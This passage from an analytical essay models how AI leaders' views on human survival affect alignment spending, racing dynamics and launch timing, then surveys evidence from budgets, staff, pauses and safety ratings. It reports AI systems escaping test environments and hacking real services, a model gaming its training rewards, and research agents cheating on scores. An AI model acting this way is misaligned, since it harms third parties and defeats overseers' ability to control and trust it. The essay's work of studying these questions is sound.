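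The floor in the last row represents any outside pressure, such as a law or a large customer's demands, that forces the company to spend at least $5bn. It closes about two-fifths of the gap in spending and about two-thirds of the gap in risk. The caring leader already spends more than $5bn, so the floor would not affect that leader's spending.

The tenfold increase in risk depends heavily on the formula. If each doubling of spending only halved the risk, a leader who counted a tenth of the loss would run about three times the risk, not ten. The result also depends on whether spending can remove all of the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes in his baseline case that it can remove at most half. With that assumption in the model above, the caring leader spends $6.4bn and leaves a risk of 2.6%, while the indifferent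 leader spends $1.8bn and leaves 3.5%. The belief then has a larger effect on the budget than before, but a much smaller proportional effect on the risk.

The caring leader in this example puts a weight of only $1,800bn on humanity, or about $225 for each person alive. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. A leader who applied that figure to everyone would put the loss at $80 quadrillion but would spend only $29bn, less than four times as much as the caring leader. Spending rises with the logarithm of the loss, so most of the difference between leaders comes from whether they give humanity any substantial weight.

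### Leaders who want a worthy successor

A leader who accepts only a worthy successor would still see a takeover by an unworthy AI as a loss. We can represent this loss by replacing humanity's term with V·q, where V is the value the leader puts on a future run by a worthy successor and q is the chance that an unaligned AI would be unworthy.

Suppose V is $1,800bn, the weight the caring leader gives to humanity. If the leader thinks an unaligned AI has a 90% chance of being unworthy, the total loss is $1,820bn and the leader spends $7.6bn, almost as much as the caring leader. If the leader thinks the chance is only 10%, the total loss falls to $380bn, spending falls to $4.5bn and the residual risk rises to about 0.5%.

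A leader who expected a worthy successor to be wonderful might value it at ten times as much, $18,000bn. That leader would spend as much as the caring leader even with q at one in ten. So a company could do well on safety spending under someone who would be glad to see humans replaced. An interviewer would learn more by asking such a leader how likely a misaligned AI is to be worthy than by asking how wonderful a worthy one would be.

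### Why a launch date can flip

A leader can trim a budget by any amount, but a company either delays a launch or it doesn't. Suppose late testing uncovers a fault. Both leaders agree that the system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a delay costing $2bn would cut this to 0.5%.

The delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point, so it is worth 0.005 times the loss that the leader counts. That is $10bn to the caring leader, who delays, and $1bn to the indifferent leader, who launches.

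Dividing the cost of the delay by the reduction in risk gives $400bn, the loss at which a leader would see launching and delaying as equally good. A leader who put the loss at $390bn would launch, and one who put it at $410bn would delay, though their safety budgets would differ by only about $0.1bn. A small difference in what two leaders value can therefore change whether they launch while barely changing what they spend on safety.

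Most delays are therefore also not evidence of whether a leader is indifferent. Both leaders would accept a delay that cost less than $1bn and refuse one that cost more than $10bn. An indifferent leader could accept many cheap delays and look responsible until an expensive one came along. Likewise, a leader who follows ten inexpensive safety recommendations may still overrule an expensive eleventh.

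A company can release a system to a few customers first, which splits one large launch decision into several smaller ones. A leader indifferent to human survival might make some of these decisions the same way as a leader who cares about it.

### Racing against other companies

So far neither leader has had a rival, although losing ground to rivals is a large part of the downside of delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

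Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake nearly any rival by taking fewer precautions.

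Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the teams' enmity toward each other. At e = 0 they don't care which team wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. The easiest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

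s = μ/(e·n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity, more teams and a smaller role for skill all make teams less safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Lower enmity reduces the risk in both cases. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows when it has to skimp on safety.

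In the original model, every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. Suppose every team minds disaster less and values it at d instead. Subtracting d from every payoff and dividing by 1 − d leaves the teams' choices unchanged and returns a team's own success to 1 and a disaster to 0. A rival's success is then worth 1 − e/(1 − d), so this is the original game with a higher enmity, e/(1 − d).

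If e is 0.4 and d is 0.5, for example, the teams behave as if their enmity were 0.8. Caring half as much about disaster has the same effect as disliking a rival's victory twice as much. This equivalence holds as long as d is no greater than 1 − e. If d is larger, the teams would rather have a disaster than let a rival succeed, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

For two teams with μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.4, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

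| What the teams know | Disaster worth 0 | Disaster worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 69% |
| Only their own capability | 76% | 81% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

These results are not forecasts, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. At μ = 0.8, two teams that know nothing would choose total safety if they valued disaster at 0, but would have a 50% chance of disaster if they valued it at 0.5. When μ is close to zero, every team abandons safety, however much its leader values human survival. When enmity is zero, every team that prefers success to disaster at all chooses total safety, because in this model the only reason to skimp on safety is to beat a rival. Indifference to survival does the most harm between these extremes, where leaders are competing but still have some choice about safety.

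In reality, one company might have an indifferent leader while its rivals do not. Armstrong and colleagues suggest in a footnote that enmity could vary between teams, and we can calculate the effect for the two teams in the first row of the table. If both teams dreaded disaster, each would choose a safety level of about 0.63. If one were indifferent, valuing a disaster at 0.5, it would choose 0.43, and its careful rival would drop to 0.48 to keep up. The probability of disaster would rise from 38% to 55%.

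The careful team cut its precautions only because of its rival. The two teams ended up almost equally unsafe, so someone comparing them might conclude that the indifferent leader's views made little difference. If real companies respond to each other in this way, comparing them will understate the harm that an indifferent leader does.

### Is self-interest enough?

The indifferent leader in the spending model still spends $3.2bn on safety because they value the company and their own life at $200bn. A defender of such leaders could argue that this is fine, because someone who doesn't want to die doesn't also need to care about humanity.

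Jones's paper gives this argument its best support. He asks how much a society of people who care only about themselves should spend to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. At the US value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the country's annual economic output per person.

In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the danger comes after ten years, and spending a year's GDP on the problem would eliminate half of the risk that spending can remove. Jones calculates that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, which would lower it to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview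 with Stanford's business school, Jones said, "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

Caring about others still raises spending a lot. When Jones adds concern for one future generation as large as the present population, spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Purely selfish people would therefore spend a little over half as much as mildly altruistic ones. But the remaining risk would be only about a fifth higher, at 0.67% instead of 0.56%, because half of the original 1% risk would remain however much anyone spent.

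But Jones's selfish person stands for an entire population, which shares both the cost and the benefit of safety. An AI company's leader is one person, who might value his or her life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 to the leader, which would hardly affect a decision about billions of dollars. The leader would also have no selfish reason to count the $100,000 that each of the other eight billion people might pay. Jones notes that there are "clearly huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs", meaning that most of the harm they risk would fall on outsiders.

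A rich founder may value his or her own life far above $10 million, and most of the money at stake belongs to other shareholders. In the spending model, someone who paid the full cost of safety would spend nothing unless he or she valued survival at more than $40bn. A founder who owned 10% of the company would bear only a tenth of the cost, so self-preservation alone would justify some spending if the founder valued his or her life at more than $4bn. For a chief executive with a 1% stake, the threshold would be $400m. A selfish leader with a smaller stake should therefore be more willing to spend the company's money on safety.

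Competition weakens this motive. Jones told Gilson that the labs face a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that slowing down wouldn't stop the others and that it may be safer than its rivals. A leader who expects to be killed by a competitor's AI anyway has less to gain from their own company's precautions.

### When people gain from taking the risk

The desire to survive can also be a reason to launch AI sooner. The spending model includes what people lose if AI kills them, but not what they gain if AI goes well. Someone who expects AI to make them much richer or let them live much longer may accept a large chance of dying.

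In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studied how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money stops making people happier. With log utility, a common assumption under which each doubling of income is worth the same, people would accept a one-in-three chance that AI kills everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) reports that the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less if people are more risk averse, because someone who is already comfortable would rather live longer than consume more. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

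*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. If that is right, a leader's wish to stay alive protects everyone else less than it seems to.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from concern for the people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years of life. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching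 raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A 97% limit is far less shocking when waiting is possible, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay for different starting risks. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch immediately at a starting risk of 5%, wait about eight months at 20%, and wait more than nine years at 50%.

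At that rate of progress, Bostrom's assumptions imply launching once the risk falls to about 19%. The caring leader in the spending model pays to get the risk down to 0.1%, and even the indifferent leader gets it down to 1%. A leader who cared about every living person and accepted Bostrom's assumptions would therefore launch at a far higher risk than either of them would accept. A leader's expectations about what AI will do for people can affect the launch decision more than whether the leader cares about them.

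The rule works the same way for a selfish leader, and its effect is stronger if the leader is old. Someone who expected to live only another 20 years would launch at a risk of about 32%. People who hope to live forever as software therefore have good reasons to pay for alignment, but may be reluctant to wait for it.

When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years. He also finds that if safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to move quickly toward the capability, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

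The calculation leaves out future generations, and Bostrom stresses that it does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered. One commenter objected that people want things other than extra years of life, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances.

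The most serious weakness is that the simple version adds up years regardless of who gets them. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also raise the average, though few of those killed would have agreed to it. Bostrom's later versions, in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, reduce this problem but still allow launches at high risk.

Still, a leader could sincerely believe the surgery argument, so launching early at high risk is poor evidence of indifference unless we know what the leader expected other people to gain. The safety budget can help us judge the leader's motive. On Bostrom's assumptions, if research halved the risk every year instead of cutting it by a tenth, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 3%. A leader in a hurry to save lives should therefore spend heavily on alignment, since faster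 progress allows an earlier and safer launch. If a leader rushes and also spends little, the wish to save lives is a less convincing explanation.

### What the model gets wrong

Nobody knows the function p(x). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these estimates are opinions. Nobody has measured how a billion dollars of alignment research changes the risk, so the value of k is a guess.

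The amount a leader spends depends only on p0, the risk they believe exists without safety spending, multiplied by L, the loss they count from a catastrophe. Suppose a caring leader counts ten times the loss that an indifferent leader does, but thinks the risk is 0.5% rather than 5%. Both will spend $3.2bn, and if the true risk without that spending is 5%, both will leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. Launch decisions also depend on beliefs about risk, since a leader who thinks a delay would remove very little risk will refuse it however much he or she values humanity. We therefore can't infer indifference from a budget or launch date without knowing how dangerous the leader thought the system was.

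Real leaders also don't set budgets by minimising a function. They may copy a rival, add 10% to last year's figure, or give the safety team whatever the product teams leave. A belief about the value of humanity might never come up in these decisions, in which case the model would exaggerate its effect. The model could also understate the effect, because no value of L captures the view that controlling AIs is wrong. Someone who holds that view would object to research on control even if it were free.

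Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, whether its AI ruins one industry or kills everyone on Earth. The leader's concern for human survival therefore matters more at a small developer than at a large one. If the company in the example were worth $10bn instead of $150bn, an indifferent leader would count a loss of only $60bn, spend $0.8bn on safety and leave a 3.3% chance of catastrophe. A caring leader would count a loss of $1,860bn and want to spend $7.7bn, more than three-quarters of the company's value, but investors would probably refuse to pay for it.

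## How to measure a company's investment in alignment

The spending model uses invented figures because outsiders don't know what any AI company spends on alignment. They have to judge from partial signs, such as a grant, a pledge of computing power, a resignation or a delayed launch. Most of these signs also reflect safety work that has little to do with alignment.

### Alignment and other safety work

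OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports two test results for Astra, then the company's newest model, that are easy to confuse. In the first test, people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

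The first result is about content filtering, which stops people from misusing a model. The second is about alignment, because nobody had asked the models to attack those systems.

Cybersecurity, another separate category, stops thieves from copying a model and, increasingly, prevents the model from escaping. Product testing measures what a model can do and whether it works. Astra's perfect score on an exploit-writing test helped OpenAI decide which safeguards the model needed, but the test didn't change how Astra behaves.

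Monitoring is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists it separately from alignment and security, as a way to detect and respond to bad behaviour. Monitoring belongs with the work of keeping AIs correctable, because it helps people stop an AI whose goals are bad, even though it doesn't improve those goals.

A leader who is indifferent to human survival still has commercial reasons to pay for filters, security and product tests, because customers notice when those fail. A company could therefore have a large and growing safety budget while spending very little on the work that the leader's beliefs would affect most.

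### Money

Companies choose which alignment spending to announce, and they tend to announce gifts. OpenAI, for example, gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. Such gifts do support alignment, but they don't show how much a company spends on it internally.

Company accounts are not much more helpful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share covers capability research as well as safety. Gan also quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use.

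Gan's own model starts with 5% of computing power going to safety research, but this figure is an assumption, not a measurement. The real figure would be hard to determine even with full access to a company's books, because safety research can also make an AI model more capable. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

The best-known yardstick for spending comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. They justified the figure by the size of the stakes, whereas Jones tried to calculate one from the risk.

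The one-third target also covers far more than alignment. It includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against misuse, so a company could reach the target and still neglect alignment. Comparing shares of research budgets can also mislead when companies differ in size. A third of a $1bn budget is $333m, while 5% of a $20bn budget is $1bn.

### Share of computing power

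Chips are scarce and easy to count, so how a company allocates them should show its priorities better than a press release does. In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise about chip allocation that outsiders could later check.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company warned that such systems could lead to human extinction. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

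OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Six people familiar with its work said in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that the team never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said that the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

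Sutskever's departure became public the same week, and Leike resigned soon after. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop reported that he also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company. But six people agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the team got much less than it had been led to expect. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

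It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or just 1–2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI would have been on schedule even if the New Yorker's figure was right. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work.

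The words "to date" weakened the promise further by tying it to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much the company added later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, for example, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the company's total in the first year but less than 0.2% in the fourth. Even 20% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.7% of the total by then. A pledge of a fixed share of all future computing power would have been worth much more.

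The refusals are stronger evidence than the missed percentage because someone at OpenAI repeatedly had to choose between this team and another use for the chips, and usually chose the other use. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned. A sixth said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Several said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, so the computing budget for preventing extinction seems to have depended heavily on his standing at the company.

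This could all have happened even if Altman cared about human survival. Leike blamed a focus on products, and a leader who dreaded extinction might also favour products if rivals were close behind. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI invested less in long-term alignment than it had advertised, but poor evidence about why.

OpenAI kept working on alignment. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that the company would fold the team into its broader research, and Kahn writes that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. In its August 2026 post on pacing, OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Spreading the work this way may be better, but outsiders can no longer compare the resources one team needs with those it gets.

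OpenAI also had a later group called Mission Alignment, which it dissolved in February 2026, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), an anonymous post on the blog Intelligibberish. Even if that is right, it tells us little about OpenAI's investment in alignment, because the group had six people and its job was to turn safety principles into daily practice, not to research how to control a superintelligence.

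OpenAI's pacing post gives a different 20% figure, estimating that monitoring the company's models uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is a real use of resources, but it is not 20% of the company's total computing power, and it doesn't include research into giving AIs the right goals.

### Staff

Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI (AI about as capable as a person) had left by August 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for any large developer since. The closest substitute is a judgment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

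The number of safety staff at a company depends on which jobs count as safety work. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company could honestly describe that as a large increase in safety staff, though those engineers may not have done any alignment work. Departures are also an ambiguous measure, since the company may replace the people who leave.

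Headcount is also becoming a worse measure because AI systems can now do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

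The score for each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that the new method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would close half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A method scored zero overall without improvement on every test, so an agent could not succeed by fixing a narrow version of the fault.

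For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the humans. The human researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they detected cheating.

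An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips used to train the small models. For an earlier experiment, Anthropic estimated the cost at $22 an hour, including training.

A company could now dismiss half of its alignment researchers, run thousands of agents instead, and get more of this kind of work done. Another could employ hundreds of researchers but give them too few chips to test their ideas. The Superalignment team, which had about 25 people, complained of roughly this shortage. We can't interpret a headcount without knowing how much computing power the staff can use.

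Agents have so far succeeded on tasks where they can test whether they have improved the model. Chen and colleagues contrast these tasks with problems such as supervising an AI whose work people cannot check, where an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. Those problems bear most directly on loss of control. The number of people working on them would still be informative, but companies rarely publish anything so specific.

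### Published research

The main advantage of counting papers is that anyone can do it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, so it doesn't show how a particular company divides its effort.

Companies can also do important work and keep it private, either to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid embarrassment. This problem is growing because leading AI companies are disclosing less, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A company can also publish a good paper while giving the team behind it too few resources. The Superalignment team was short of chips when it released its well-known December 2023 study on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one.

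Paper counts will be an even worse measure of investment if agents write the papers. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents had to write a short paper about each method before testing it. A company that wanted to look productive could publish thousands of such papers.

A publication is more convincing when it damages the company that released it. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The admission is some evidence that Anthropic is willing to share bad news that other developers can learn from. It also shows that a company can work hard on alignment without knowing how well the work has succeeded.

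### Launches delayed

Because delays are costly, they can be better evidence than pledges. But a "pause" can mean anything from stopping one experiment to withholding a product. We need to know what the company stopped, how much the pause cost it, and whether anyone had been harmed before the pause.

The two most important cases so far come from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three real computer systems because a contractor's test environment had been left open to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

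| Company | What it stopped | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | After the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | After the attack, but before any known harm from Astra |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | After its models entered real systems |
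| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models, for several weeks | After its models entered real systems |

OpenAI's pauses covered only some of its work. Forlini reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. But the pauses were more than symbolic. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research systems, then decided case by case which work could resume. When it restarted the largest run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

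The attack was only one of the reasons OpenAI slowed down. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person's help. Astra had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack, so here OpenAI was responding to what a model might do, which is more impressive than stopping after an accident. However, its safety policy already committed it to pause development at that level of capability. OpenAI still deserves some credit for keeping its word, since Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had withdrawn a similar pledge in February.

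The total cost is mostly unknown. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, an estimate that excludes the cost of the delay. OpenAI said the new security work had "incurred great cost" but didn't give a number. Astra's release date was unclear before the company announced the delay, so outsiders can't tell how late it was.

OpenAI had an obvious business reason to stop its models from hacking other companies, whatever Altman thinks of humanity's future. The pauses would be better evidence of concern for human survival if we knew they cost OpenAI far more than it stood to lose from another attack.

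Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its systems. This was a strange kind of safety investment, since the tests exist to find dangers. It prevented more break-ins, but for a while the company also learned less about what the models could do. A company loses little by halting a test unless a launch has to wait for the results.

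The pause in training was a larger step, but a limited one. Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic's own post says that the pause applied to "higher-risk" training environments. Training environments are the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused training by 31 August.

The best evidence of Anthropic's investment in alignment is work it did months before its models' break-ins became public. In February, it noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier version. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems with more than 10% of the tasks and brought them back only after fixing them.

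But we know about these decisions because Anthropic described them on 31 August, when it had a strong incentive to look careful. It has not said how much the decisions delayed any product. The work did not prevent the break-ins, though Anthropic suspects they would have been worse without it.

### Safety advice that changed a decision

The most direct test of a leader is whether they follow safety advice when doing so is expensive, but outsiders can hardly ever observe this.

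Outsiders can sometimes find out who has the power to ignore safety advice. The AI Safety Index urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also says that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. These are important weaknesses, but leaders who can override safety advice may never do so.

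Refusals occasionally become public. OpenAI's leaders turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers mistook the warnings for false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. That mistake had no obvious connection to what Anthropic's leaders believe. People at every level of a company reject warnings, often because most warnings turn out to be wrong.

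OpenAI's new monitoring procedure could eventually provide better evidence. The system is meant to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of spotting serious misbehaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI could publish how many alerts it received, how often staff paused work, and how often an executive reversed the pause.

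Even those numbers could mislead, because a safety team that expects refusal may stop asking, leaving the company with a record of always following advice. Advice is easy to follow when it requires little sacrifice, so an interviewer should ask which accepted safety recommendation required the most sacrifice from the company, which rejected one would have required the most, and what happened after each decision. It also helps to ask what the leader had already planned to do, since advice that matched the plan didn't change the decision.

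### The AI Safety Index

Outside ratings combine many of these measures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute collected public documents and survey answers from nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

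The table, from the Future of Life Institute summary, gives the overall grades and the two areas most relevant to alignment.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | F |
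| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not rated | F | F |

The overall grade is a poor measure of investment in alignment. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much a company discloses and nine concern present-day harms, while only four concern existential safety. The experts choose how to weigh the evidence, so these counts don't translate directly into grades, but a secretive company would probably do badly even if it did a lot of alignment work. The existential safety grade is more relevant, but six of the nine companies got an F, so we can't tell from it which of them invests least.

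The institute openly hopes the index will pressure companies, and some of its experts are prominent critics of the industry. This could make all the grades harsher, but it is less likely to explain why Anthropic scores so much better than xAI, since the same people graded both. The evidence also ends on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or the pauses that followed.

The experts' comments are sometimes more useful than their grades. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported this. The experts also concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how their companies behaved. If leaders' promises about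 safety are a poor guide to their conduct, their remarks about humanity's replacement may be a poor guide too, and a leader who welcomes replacement could run a more careful company than one who says human survival comes first.

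## Comparing companies whose leaders hold different views

If accepting humanity's replacement weakens investment in alignment, companies whose leaders accept it should invest less than similar companies whose leaders don't. Two men who have controlled a large AI developer have faced prominent accusations of accepting it. Larry Page ran Google, and then its parent company Alphabet, until December 2019. Elon Musk, who is also Page's main accuser, runs xAI.

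### Google under Larry Page

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described an argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times, Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were based on silicon.

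Musk told a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accuses of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk said Page had predicted an AI utopia at a meeting in 2015 and called him a "specieist" for worrying about the risks. Musk told the court that he would never have started OpenAI without that insult.

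Musk added details in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls staying at Page's house once or twice a month and discussing AI with him dozens of times or more. At his birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk told Page that they had to make sure humans still existed in the future, and not just machine consciousness. After the insult, Musk asked Page whose team he was on. He decided that Page, who was in charge of most of the world's AI talent and computing power, did not seem to care whether humanity survived.

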